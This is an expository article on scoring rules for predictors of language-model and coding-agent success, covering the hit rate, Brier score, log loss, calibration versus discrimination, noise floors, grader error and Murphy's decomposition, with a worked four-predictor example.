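# Scoring rules for predictors of language model behavior

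## What a predictor forecasts and what a grade should show

A predictor of language model behavior states in advance, usually as a probability, whether a language model (the target model) will succeed at a task or what it will answer. The predictor may be a person, a second language model, a classifier trained on the target model's past results (researchers often call this an assessor), or the target model itself, if someone asks for its chance of success before it begins. The outcome is what the grader later checks the forecast against, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In programming, automated tests often determine the outcome. For the 147,002 runs of coding agents that *Continue or Restart?* (2026) analyzes, a test harness applied the agent's final patch (its proposed change to the code) and ran the project's tests.

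The share of test tasks on which the target model succeeds is its success rate, also called base accuracy:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks on which the target model succeeds}}{\text{tasks in the test}}$$

Benchmarks usually publish this number. It gives no hint of which tasks will fail, and a predictor is supposed to fill that gap.

Suppose a software team gives bug fixes to a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. Reading every patch takes the engineers time, and merging every patch unread lets mistakes into the product. They want to read the doubtful patches and merge the rest, so they need a probability of success for each task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an engineer in this position who needs to fix a fault in a login service. The forecast probability of success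 is 72% before any code is written and 92% once the patch exists, but the patch fails.

How much harm a bad forecast does depends on whether anyone checks the agent's work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, yet unacceptable when it runs alone. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) argue in *PredictaBoard* that a less accurate system can be safer than a more accurate one if people can tell where it will fail.

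### Four predictors for one target model

In a hypothetical test, a target model attempts 1,000 coding tasks and succeeds on 950, a success rate of 0.95. Before the test, four predictors each gave every task a probability of success. Two of them, B and C, flagged the same 100 tasks as doubtful, perhaps because the bug reports were vague. The target model succeeds on 60 of the flagged tasks and 890 of the other 900.

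| Predictor | Forecast on the 100 flagged tasks (60 succeed, 40 fail) | Forecast on the other 900 tasks (890 succeed, 10 fail) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.989 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Predictor A makes a constant forecast, meaning that it gives every task the same probability of success, and that probability matches the actual success rate. D also makes a constant forecast, but its probability is too high. B and C both identify a tenth of the tasks that contains four fifths of the failures.

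That helps the engineers a good deal. If they have time to read 100 patches, they can read the ones flagged by B or C and find 40 of the 50 bad patches. The other 10 are among the 900 they leave unread, or about 1 in 90. A and D don't help them choose which patches to read. If they read 100 at random, they would find about 5 bad patches, and the other 45 would go into the product.

### Calibration and discrimination

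B combines two virtues that none of the other three has together. The first is calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if, over the long run, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur, and likewise for the other probabilities he uses. A is calibrated because it forecast 0.95 for every task and 95% of the tasks succeeded. B is also calibrated, since 60 of the 100 tasks it forecast at 0.60 succeeded, as did 890 of the 900 it forecast at 0.989 (890/900 rounds to 0.989). C's forecasts are too low, by 10 percentage points on the flagged tasks and by about 19 on the rest. D's are 5 points too high.

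The second virtue is discrimination, the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures. B and C discriminate equally well because they split the tasks into the same two groups and rank the same group higher. A and D don't discriminate at all because each gives every task the same probability.

A predictor can therefore have either virtue without the other, as A and C show. Foster and Hart (2022) show the same thing in *Calibeating* with an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Another forecaster, who gives 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but is off by 25 percentage points every time. Foster and Hart treat forecasting as two tasks, sorting the days into bins and then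 assigning a probability to each bin.

Wrong labels are easier to fix than a failure to separate tasks. After enough tasks, anyone can see from the record that C's "0.80" means about 0.989 and substitute the right number. The same fix can't turn A into B, because A puts all the tasks in one bin and its forecasts give no basis for splitting them. A stronger reason to distrust calibration as a test of expertise is that it doesn't require any. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does, and so without knowing any meteorology.

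Labels still matter when a decision depends on the stated probability. Suppose that instead of reading a fixed number of patches, the engineers merge unread any patch given at least a 90% chance of being right. With B, they correctly merge the 900 and read the 100. With A or D, they merge everything. With C, they merge nothing because its highest forecast is 0.80, so they read every patch even though 95% are fine. C ranks the patches as well as B does, but a rule based on the stated probability can't use that ranking.

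Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models a series of nine coding contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. As the results came in, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and its profits rose, although its forecasts separated feasible tasks from infeasible ones no better than at the start. GPT-4.1 barely changed how many it accepted and continued to roughly break even.

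Some real predictors also behave like D. Kaddour and colleagues had models forecast success on 100 difficult software tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the work began averaged 99%, but its success rate was 22%. D's error is smaller, 5 points compared with Gemini's 77, because D's target model nearly always succeeds. In the same study, GPT-5.2-Codex was badly overconfident when judging finished patches, and a standard statistical rescaling of its forecasts removed almost all of the miscalibration. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so a random good patch still ranked above a random bad one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

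Calibration can improve without a matching improvement in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each for its confidence after every task. Calibration was noticeably better in the newer models. Discrimination generally improved on a simulated customer-service benchmark but not on GAIA, a set of web-browsing and reasoning tasks, where it got worse in some of the latest models.

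### Why the hit rate fails

The obvious way to grade a predictor is by its hit rate, which is the share of its forecasts that were right when any forecast above one half counts as "will succeed" and any other counts as "will fail". On the 1,000 tasks, A, B and D all have a hit rate of 95%, because their forecasts are all above one half and so count as "will succeed" on every task. Any predictor that always predicts success has a hit rate equal to the target model's success rate, however much information it has about the tasks.

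B can't break the tie by forecasting better within its two groups. The target model succeeds on most of the tasks B flags as doubtful, so "will succeed" is still the best forecast for each of them. To beat 95%, a predictor would have to find a group of tasks in which failures outnumber successes. Such groups may be hard to find when the target model fails only one time in twenty.

C scores below the other predictors, which tie at 95%. Its forecast of 0.50 on the 100 flagged tasks is not above one half, so under the hit rate these count as forecasts of failure, of which 40 are correct and 60 wrong. With the 890 correct calls on the other tasks, C scores 93%, two points below a predictor that cannot tell tasks apart. If C had forecast 0.51 instead of 0.50, it would also have scored 95%.

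*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how meteorologists met this problem in the nineteenth century. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States. He was right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have been right 98.2% of the time by always forecasting "no tornado", since there had been only 51 tornadoes. Gilbert found a "serious fallacy" in treating the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult when one event is so rare.

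Finley was in C's position, though, and the comparison with "no tornado" understates how useful his forecasts were. A tornado occurred on 28 of the 100 occasions when he forecast one, compared with fewer than 2% of all occasions, so his warnings identified times and places with about fifteen times the usual risk. The other 72 warnings were false alarms, which lowered his hit rate.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) grades predictions of whether a given failure mode, meaning a particular kind of misbehavior, will emerge in a model after further training on a given dataset. The failure mode emerges in about 22% of cases, so a forecaster that always answers "no" is right about 78% of the time. The study therefore also measures accuracy on a test set resampled so that the failure mode emerges in half the cases, and it uses separate data to choose the cutoff between "yes" and "no" instead of fixing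 it at one half.

The same treatment would help with the 1,000 tasks. If successes and failures counted equally and the cutoff lay between the forecasts for the two groups, B would score about 87% and A 50%. But C would also score 87%, because B and C differ only in their probabilities, which a yes-or-no call discards. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts coding agents' success on individual tasks, gives two reasons for measuring ranking instead of accuracy: ranking remains reliable when one outcome is much more common than the other, and it needs no cutoff.

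### From rain to language models

The practice of scoring probability forecasts comes from weather forecasting. By 1950 meteorologists had been arguing about how to verify forecasts for more than half a century. Brier (1950) gave one reason in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. A forecaster who knows the scoring system may start "playing the system" and forecast something other than what he expects to happen. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be scored in a way that gave them no motive to do this. His measure, now called the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The main alternative is log loss, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

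Brier's short paper argued that a forecaster like predictor A, who cannot tell one occasion from another, should give the long-run frequency every time, which is better than always predicting the most likely event with certainty. Brier also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show that forecasts are useful. One must also know how often the forecaster uses each probability, and the most useful forecasts generally lie near 0 or 1.

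Most people who now grade predictors of language models are researchers at universities and public or nonprofit institutes. Barkan, Black and Sourbut, for instance, work at the RAND Corporation, the UK AI Security Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. They asked models to forecast their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Many such studies report calibration and discrimination separately, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does for models' assessments of their own performance on 38 kinds of task.

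Separate scores for calibration and ranking are not enough to decide which predictor is better. A and B score the same on calibration, although A found none of the failures. C matches B on ranking even though every probability it gave was wrong. When the target model succeeds 95 times in 100, even D will score respectably on many measures. A grader therefore still needs to know which rules reward B for finding where the failures are concentrated, and how large that reward is compared with the score of a constant forecast.

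## Fixing the outcome, the labels and the moment of the forecast

In the test of 1,000 coding tasks, the target model attempted each task once, nobody disputed which attempts had succeeded, and all four predictors gave their probabilities beforehand. Anyone grading a real predictor has to decide how many times the model attempts each task, how to judge success, and when to collect the forecasts. These choices can change which predictor scores best.

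### One answer or the chance of success

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A grader can therefore compare a forecast of 0.9 with the result of a single answer, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, or with the model's success probability on that task, which is the share of correct answers it would give over very many attempts. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call agreement with single results "response calibration" and agreement with the success probability "capability calibration".

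Whether to forecast a single result or the success probability depends on the decision. Engineers who are about to merge a patch care about that patch. Someone deciding how many attempts to pay for, or which model to send a task to, needs the success probability, and a single result is a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues treated the result of one answer as if it were the success probability and used it to estimate the chance that at least one of 64 attempts would succeed. On 500 mathematics problems, with the small open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as the target model, the mean squared error was 0.094. The error fell to 0.015 when they instead used forecasts from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the target model's internal activations before the model answers.

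Under the Brier score, the two outcomes have a simple relation. Let $s$ be the forecast for a task, $C$ the result of one answer (1 or 0) and $\mu$ the success probability. Averaged over the answers the model might give,

$$E[(s-C)^2] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

This follows from writing $s-C$ as $(s-\mu)+(\mu-C)$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because $C$ equals $\mu$ on average. The term $(\mu-C)^2$ averages to $\mu(1-\mu)$, the variance of a result that is 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all tasks then shows that the expected Brier score on single answers equals the Brier score on the success probabilities plus the mean variance of correctness, which is the identity Yang and colleagues prove.

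### The noise floor

The variance term doesn't depend on the forecast, so it sets a floor on the expected squared error. If a model succeeds at a task 90% of the time, a forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 when the model succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. The average is 0.09, and no forecast based on the task alone can be expected to do better. The floor is 0.25 for a task at which the model succeeds half the time, and zero for one at which it always succeeds or always fails.

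Predictor B forecast 0.60 for each of 100 flagged tasks and 0.989 for each of the other 900. If those are the target model's true chances of success on every task in each group, B's forecasts are perfect and the floor for the whole test is about 0.034. But the same results could come from a target model that always succeeds on 60 of the flagged tasks, always fails on the other 40, and has an equally certain result on each of the remaining 900. In that case the floor is zero, and a better predictor could have identified the 40 failures.

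Distinguishing these cases takes a second attempt at each task. If the chance of success is 60% on every flagged task, the two attempts will disagree on about 48% of them. If each task's result is fixed, the two attempts will never disagree. Two independent attempts at a task disagree with probability $2\mu(1-\mu)$, so half the share of tasks on which they disagree estimates the floor.

The floor can be a large part of a real score. When Yang and colleagues used the result of one answer as a forecast of the success probability, the mean squared error for Olmo-3 on the mathematics problems was 0.037. On average, this error equals the floor, because both measure how far single results scatter around the success probability. Olmo-3 solved about 90% of the problems, so always forecasting that rate would give a Brier score of about 0.093 on single answers. Roughly 40% of that score comes from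 the model's own randomness, and the share is similar for the other two models in the study.

Subtracting the floor leaves 0.056, the constant forecast's score against the success probabilities. Olmo-3 also scored 0.056 when the researchers asked it to state its chance of solving each problem. The researchers compared that score with the 0.294 scored by a forecast drawn at random between 0 and 1, which made the stated chances look far more informative than they were.

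The floor matters less if the goal is only to rank predictors. It is the same for every predictor that sees only the task, so the expected difference between two such predictors' scores is the same whether they are scored against single answers or success probabilities. With enough tasks, one attempt at each is sufficient to find the better predictor. Repeated attempts show how much room for improvement remains.

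### Estimating the success probability

A grader can't observe a success probability directly and has to estimate it from $k$ attempts, as the share $\hat\mu$ that succeed. The estimate is noisy, which makes every predictor look slightly worse than it is:

$$E[(s-\hat\mu)^2] = (s-\mu)^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k}$$

With $k=1$, this reduces to the single-answer formula. For a task that succeeds 90% of the time, the excess is 0.09 with one attempt, 0.009 with ten and 0.0009 with a hundred. A grader who has only a few attempts per task can subtract $\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/(k-1)$ for each task, which equals the excess on average. The formula assumes that the forecast did not use the $k$ attempts. A predictor with access to them could forecast $\hat\mu$ and get a perfect score.

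Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question. They had first tested different sample sizes on a set of hard competition problems, where the standard error of the mean accuracy fell from about 0.018 with 10 answers to 0.0056 with 100, but only to 0.0040 with 200. For any one question, 100 answers still give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of a correct answer is 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

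A task on which every attempt succeeded may still have a success probability below 1, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, 20 attempts in a row will all succeed about 12% of the time.

Extra attempts at the same tasks can't replace extra tasks, because they make the results for those tasks more precise but give no information about others. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each and estimated the success rate on tasks of that kind in general. The standard error of that estimate was 0.073 when they grouped the results by task. When they counted all 400 attempts as separate tasks, it was 0.025, which is far too low.

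### Judging whether an answer is correct

Automated tests can check a patch, but many studies of predictors use questions with free-text answers, which a grader has to compare with a reference answer. Older graders count the words the two answers share. Newer ones use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether the answers mean the same thing. Both kinds make mistakes, and how much these distort a predictor's score depends on whether they are related to its forecasts.

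Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work this out for AUROC, the probability that a random success got a higher forecast than a random failure. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the forecasts, they pull the measured AUROC toward 0.5, the value for guessing. They don't change the expected order of the predictors, as long as the labels are better than chance. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a grader that flips a share $p$ of the labels at random, when successes and failures are equally common:

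$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

Predictor B has an AUROC of about 0.87, so by this formula a grader that flips 5% of the labels would reduce it to 0.83. But successes and failures are far from equally common in the test of 1,000 tasks, which has 950 good patches and 50 bad ones. A grader with that error rate would mark about 48 good patches and 48 bad ones as failures. Half of the recorded failures would then be good patches, and B's measured AUROC would fall to 0.68. This problem is easy to fix here, because someone can recheck all 95 or so recorded failures by hand.

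Mistakes that correlate with the forecasts do more harm because they favor some predictors over others. Many predictors in this literature are uncertainty measures, which researchers compute from the target model's own output. A simple one multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its answer. Every factor is below 1, so the measure gives long answers high uncertainty.

ROUGE-L, a popular word-overlap grader, also penalizes length. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Only one of the six words matches, so the ROUGE-L score (in its usual F1 form) is 0.29 out of 1. This is below the common cutoff of 0.5, so the answer is marked wrong. A measure that gives long answers low confidence then seems good at finding errors.

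Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven graders, on four question-answering datasets and four models. The ranking of the measures changed with the grader. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty measure, was competitive under the graders based on word overlap or text similarity but came last under the language-model judges.

Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers to find out which graders were reliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.80 to 0.85 between a judge model and each person, nearly as high as the 0.83 to 0.86 between pairs of people. It was zero for ROUGE-L with the 0.5 cutoff, which several earlier studies had used.

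A predictor can also learn a grader's bias. When Santilli and colleagues trained a probe on ROUGE-L labels, its confidence had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, compared with zero for the same kind of probe trained on labels from a language-model judge. They recommend using such a judge and checking it against human labels before applying it to a new kind of task. They also warn against using the same model as judge and predictor, since its mistakes in the two roles may coincide and inflate the predictor's score.

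A single judge may not be enough. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that measured AUROC varied between judges with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, about as large as many of the differences between uncertainty measures. Using four judges with different models and prompts halved that standard deviation, and adding more than about ten helped little. They compute the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the results. Judging all their experiments cost about $40.

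They also showed how much a researcher could gain by choosing the grader after seeing the results. One measure, based on the least likely piece of the answer, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of the question-answering tests when they averaged over judges, and in 50% when they chose the grader that gave it the best result. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. Some of the disagreement between graders was a software artifact. Widely used versions of two word-overlap graders return zero whenever the reference answer is shorter than two words for one grader or four for the other, and most of the reference answers had only one or two.

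Where possible, Ielanskyi and colleagues prefer tasks with an exact check, such as code with unit tests. Judges did badly on a dataset that asks for text meeting certain constraints, because a correct text can differ completely from the reference. An exact check gives the same label every time, but that label can be wrong. If the tests miss a fault, the faulty code counts as a success on every run.

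### What the predictor sees, and when

A predictor that reads only the bug report has a harder task than one that reads the finished patch, and the noise floor shows how different the two tasks are.

| What the predictor sees | Can its expected score beat the noise floor? | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | No | Whether to start, and with which model |
| The task and the target model's activations before it answers | No | The same |
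| Part of an unfinished run | Somewhat, as chance events in the run become visible | Whether to stop |
| The finished answer | Yes, down to zero | Whether to use the answer |

Yang and colleagues prove that the ideal forecast for a finished answer is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. On a task that succeeds 90% of the time, a predictor that checked answers perfectly would score zero, while the best possible forecast from the task alone would score 0.09. In a table that ranks forecasts made before and after the answer together, some predictors therefore score better because they had more information. For example, measuring how often five sampled answers agree scored 0.029 for Olmo-3 on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.037 for the best probe. But this method takes more compute than producing the answer, so it is no use for deciding whether to ask the model.

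Seeing more of the work doesn't always make a forecast more accurate. For the login fix, the forecast rose from 72% to 92% once there was a patch to read, but the patch was wrong. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts during the work. Confidence usually fell as a run went on (for Claude, on 97% of tasks), but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points of each other.

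*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence becomes a useful signal very late in a run. At the final step, confidence was 15 points higher than its average over the first 70% of the run when the run ended correctly, and 6 points lower when it didn't. The proposed explanation is that an agent's early confidence is about approaches it later abandons. Averaging confidence over the whole run would obscure this difference, so a published grade should state when the forecast was made.

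Forecasts from different moments may also cover different tasks. A run that crashes halfway never produces a final-step forecast. If the grader leaves such runs out of the late scores, those scores omit some of the failures included in the early scores. A fair comparison uses the same tasks at each moment and a preset rule for runs that stop partway.

### Freezing the forecasts

Predictors should submit their final forecasts before anyone collects the outcomes. Even an honest team that has seen the outcomes can improve its score by keeping the prompt that happened to work best, dropping tasks that look faulty or adjusting the probabilities to fit. The improvement may not carry over to the next set of tasks. The choice of grader should also be fixed in advance, given the jump from 12.5% to 50%.

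The record should also identify the target model's version, sampling settings and the tools it can use. Milletarì and Kundu define a success probability only for a fixed combination of model, tools and environment. If the developer updates the tools between the forecast and the test, the forecast applies to a different system from the one tested.

Freezing a forecast before the predictor sees the outcomes is harder when those outcomes are already public. A language model used as a predictor may have read a benchmark's published results during training, or it may find them online. The safest test uses outcomes produced after the predictor's training ended and gives the predictor no web access.

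### Keeping training tasks out of the test

Leakage can also come from the data used to train a predictor. Suppose a researcher runs the target model ten times on each of 1,000 tasks, then randomly puts 80% of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set. Nearly every task in the test set will also have about eight results in the training set. A predictor could just average those results. On tasks that succeed 90% of the time, its expected Brier score would be about 0.101, close to the minimum of 0.09, yet it would have no results to average for a new task.

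To prevent this, the researcher should assign each task, with all its runs, to one set or the other. Near copies, such as two reports of the same bug, should also go in the same set. Yang and colleagues set aside 500 of the 12,500 problems in a mathematics dataset for testing and used the rest to train their probes and tune the settings.

Even a clean split only shows how a predictor does on similar tasks. For the model Qwen3-8B, the probe trained on mathematics had a Brier score of 0.048 on the 500 held-out problems. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers correctly only 5% of the time, the same probe scored 0.83, so it must have given high probabilities of success to questions the model got wrong. A probe trained on a different set of factual questions scored 0.064 on SimpleQA. Anyone using a predictor on a new kind of task should first grade it on a sample of those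 tasks.

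## Grading probabilities with the Brier score and log loss

Once the forecasts are frozen and the attempts are over, each task has a forecast $s$ and an outcome $y$ (1 or 0). A scoring rule turns each pair into a loss, and the average loss over the test is the predictor's score. Most graders use one of two rules:

$$\text{Brier loss} = (s-y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln s & \text{if } y=1\\ -\ln(1-s) & \text{if } y=0\end{cases}$$

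Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. If a predictor gives a 0.95 probability that the target model will succeed and it does, the Brier score is 0.0025 and the log loss is 0.05. If the target model fails, the Brier score is 0.90 and the log loss is 3.0.

Brier published his rule in 1950, and I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) sets out the general theory and traces the idea of a proper scoring rule back at least as far as Good. A rule is proper if a predictor expects its lowest loss when it reports the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

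Papers report both scores on different scales. Brier's own version sums the squared errors for "success" and "failure", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the version above. Some recent papers still use it, including *RCProb* (2026), which extracts readable rules from classifiers. Log loss is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Neither choice changes a ranking, but anyone comparing numbers from two papers should check both.

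### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose a predictor believes that the target model will succeed with probability $p$. If it forecasts $s$, its expected Brier loss is

$$p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2=(s-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

This is the same identity that gives the noise floor, with the predictor's belief in place of the true success probability. The forecast affects only the term $(s-p)^2$, which is zero when $s=p$ and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

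For log loss, the expected loss is $L(s)=-p\ln s-(1-p)\ln(1-s)$, and its slope is

$$L'(s)=-\frac{p}{s}+\frac{1-p}{1-s}=\frac{s-p}{s(1-s)}$$

The slope is negative when $s$ is below $p$ and positive when $s$ is above $p$, so the expected loss is lowest only when the forecast $s$ equals the belief $p$. Log loss is therefore strictly proper too.

The slope of the expected Brier loss is $2(s-p)$. Under both rules, the expected loss falls as the forecast $s$ moves toward $p$, but the slope for log loss is steeper by a factor of $1/(2s(1-s))$, which is 2 at a forecast of 0.5 and about 50 at 0.99.

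Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook on fast classifiers, works through an email that has a 70% chance of being spam. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 both have 0.25. The expected log loss is 0.61 for 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. In this example, the Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, while log loss penalizes overconfidence more.

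Propriety also matters for a trained classifier, even though it has no motive to lie. If $p$ is the true success probability instead of a belief, the same algebra shows that a predictor with the right probabilities will score better than one with wrong probabilities in the long run. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, sets the honesty and accuracy results as separate exercises.

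The Brier score and log loss are only two of infinitely many strictly proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery's general theorem is easy to picture when the only outcomes are success and failure. Under the Brier score, an honest predictor that believes the probability of success is $p$ has an expected loss of $p(1-p)$. Plotted against $p$, this is a concave curve that is highest at one half. If the predictor reports $s$ instead, its expected loss is the height at $p$ of the line tangent to the curve at $s$. That line lies above the curve everywhere except at $s$, so a false report always increases the expected loss. Any other strictly concave curve gives another strictly proper rule, and the curve for log loss is the entropy, $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$.

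### Absolute error

Averaging the plain distance $|s-y|$ may look like a more natural choice than squaring it, but the result is improper. The expected loss is

$$p(1-s)+(1-p)s=p+s(1-2p)$$

which is a straight line in $s$ and so has its lowest point at one end. A predictor that thinks success more likely than not does best by forecasting 1, and one that thinks it less likely does best by forecasting 0. On a flagged task, predictor B expects an absolute error of 0.48 if it reports its 0.60 and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

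*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) works out what absolute error measures when every forecaster reports the probability that minimizes their expected error. They all report 0 or 1, so the average score is the share of wrong calls, which is one minus the hit rate. The paper also corrects the common claim, repeated by Roitman, that the hit rate is improper. The hit rate is proper because an honest forecast never has a worse expected score than a dishonest one. It isn't strictly proper, because all forecasts on the same side of one half score equally well.

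### Scores for the four predictors

| Predictor | Brier score | Log loss (nats) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.95 on every task) | 0.0475 | 0.199 | 0.095 |
| B (0.60 and 0.989) | 0.0339 | 0.122 | 0.068 |
| C (0.50 and 0.80) | 0.0670 | 0.284 | 0.236 |
| D (1.00 on every task) | 0.0500 | infinite | 0.050 |

Absolute error puts D first. B could draw level only by throwing away what it knows and forecasting 1 for all 1,000 tasks.

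The Brier score and log loss both rank B first and A second. Raising $e$ to the power of minus the log loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities a predictor gave to the actual outcomes. This mean is 0.88 for B, 0.82 for A and 0.75 for C. It is zero for D because D gave zero probability to 50 failures that happened, and even one such failure makes the mean zero.

The two rules rank different predictors last. D beats C under the Brier score, even though C's probabilities reflect where failures are concentrated and D's use no information about the tasks. On the 50 failures, C's total loss is 16.4 and D's is 50. But C gave probabilities of only 0.50 and 0.80 to the 950 tasks that succeeded, so its loss on them is 50.6, while D's is zero. Successes outnumber failures nineteen to one, so C's moderate underconfidence on the successes outweighs its advantage on the failures.

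All four Brier scores also look excellent on a scale from 0 to 1. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists several mistakes that follow from reading the score this way, including taking a low score as proof of calibration and comparing scores across datasets with different success rates. A predictor that always forecasts the success rate scores 0.25 when the target model succeeds half the time and 0.0475 when it succeeds 95% of the time. Skill scores correct for this difference in success rates by measuring each predictor against that constant forecast.

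### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973, Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that separate how well C's forecasts distinguish between tasks from how closely they match observed success rates. Tasks with the same forecast form a group. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ tasks and has forecast $s_k$ and observed success rate $o_k$. The overall success rate is $\bar o$.

Inside a group, the algebra that proved the Brier score proper applies again, with the observed share in place of the belief. The group's mean squared error is

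$$(s_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$$

Here $o_k(1-o_k)$ is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, gets from there to Murphy's result with the law of total variance: the variance of all outcomes, $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group shares around $\bar o$. Averaging the group errors and substituting gives

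$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The name "reliability" is awkward because a perfectly calibrated predictor has a reliability of zero, and larger values are worse. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses the clearer names "miscalibration" for reliability and "discrimination ability" for resolution.

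| Predictor | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| B | 0.0000 | 0.0136 | 0.0475 | 0.0339 |
| C | 0.0331 | 0.0136 | 0.0475 | 0.0670 |
| D | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0500 |

Uncertainty depends only on the target model's success rate, so it is the same for every predictor. Resolution measures discrimination, and it lowers the score. It is above zero only when a predictor sorts tasks into groups that turn out to have different success rates. For B and C, resolution is $0.1\times(0.60-0.95)^2+0.9\times(0.989-0.95)^2$, and 90% of it comes from the 100 flagged tasks. A and D each put all tasks in one group, so their resolution is zero.

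Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each part is also a difference between scores, which makes the parts easier to interpret. Reliability is how much the score improves when every forecast is replaced with the observed share for its group. Resolution is how much better these corrected forecasts score than the constant forecast. Correcting C turns it into B and lowers its score from 0.0670 to 0.0339. Correcting D turns it into A and lowers its score by only 0.0025.

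A predictor beats the constant forecast only if its resolution exceeds its reliability, a condition that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses to define a useful forecast. By that standard, C would be useful only after correction. Hebling Vieira splits the Brier score differently, with one part equal to the squared gap between the average forecast and the success rate. C's average forecast is 0.77, 18 points below the success rate, and 0.18 squared is 0.0324, nearly half of its score. Adding 0.18 to every forecast would bring C's score to 0.0346, almost level with B's. Someone with too few past outcomes to correct each group separately could still estimate this average gap.

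Resolution ignores direction, meaning whether the higher probabilities go to the tasks with the higher success rates. Suppose a predictor mixed up its labels and gave 0.989 to the 100 flagged tasks and 0.60 to the rest. Its resolution would still be 0.0136, because its two groups have the same success rates as B's. The mistake would show up in its reliability of 0.151, and its Brier score would be 0.185. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a predictor that is certain and wrong every time, which has the highest possible resolution.

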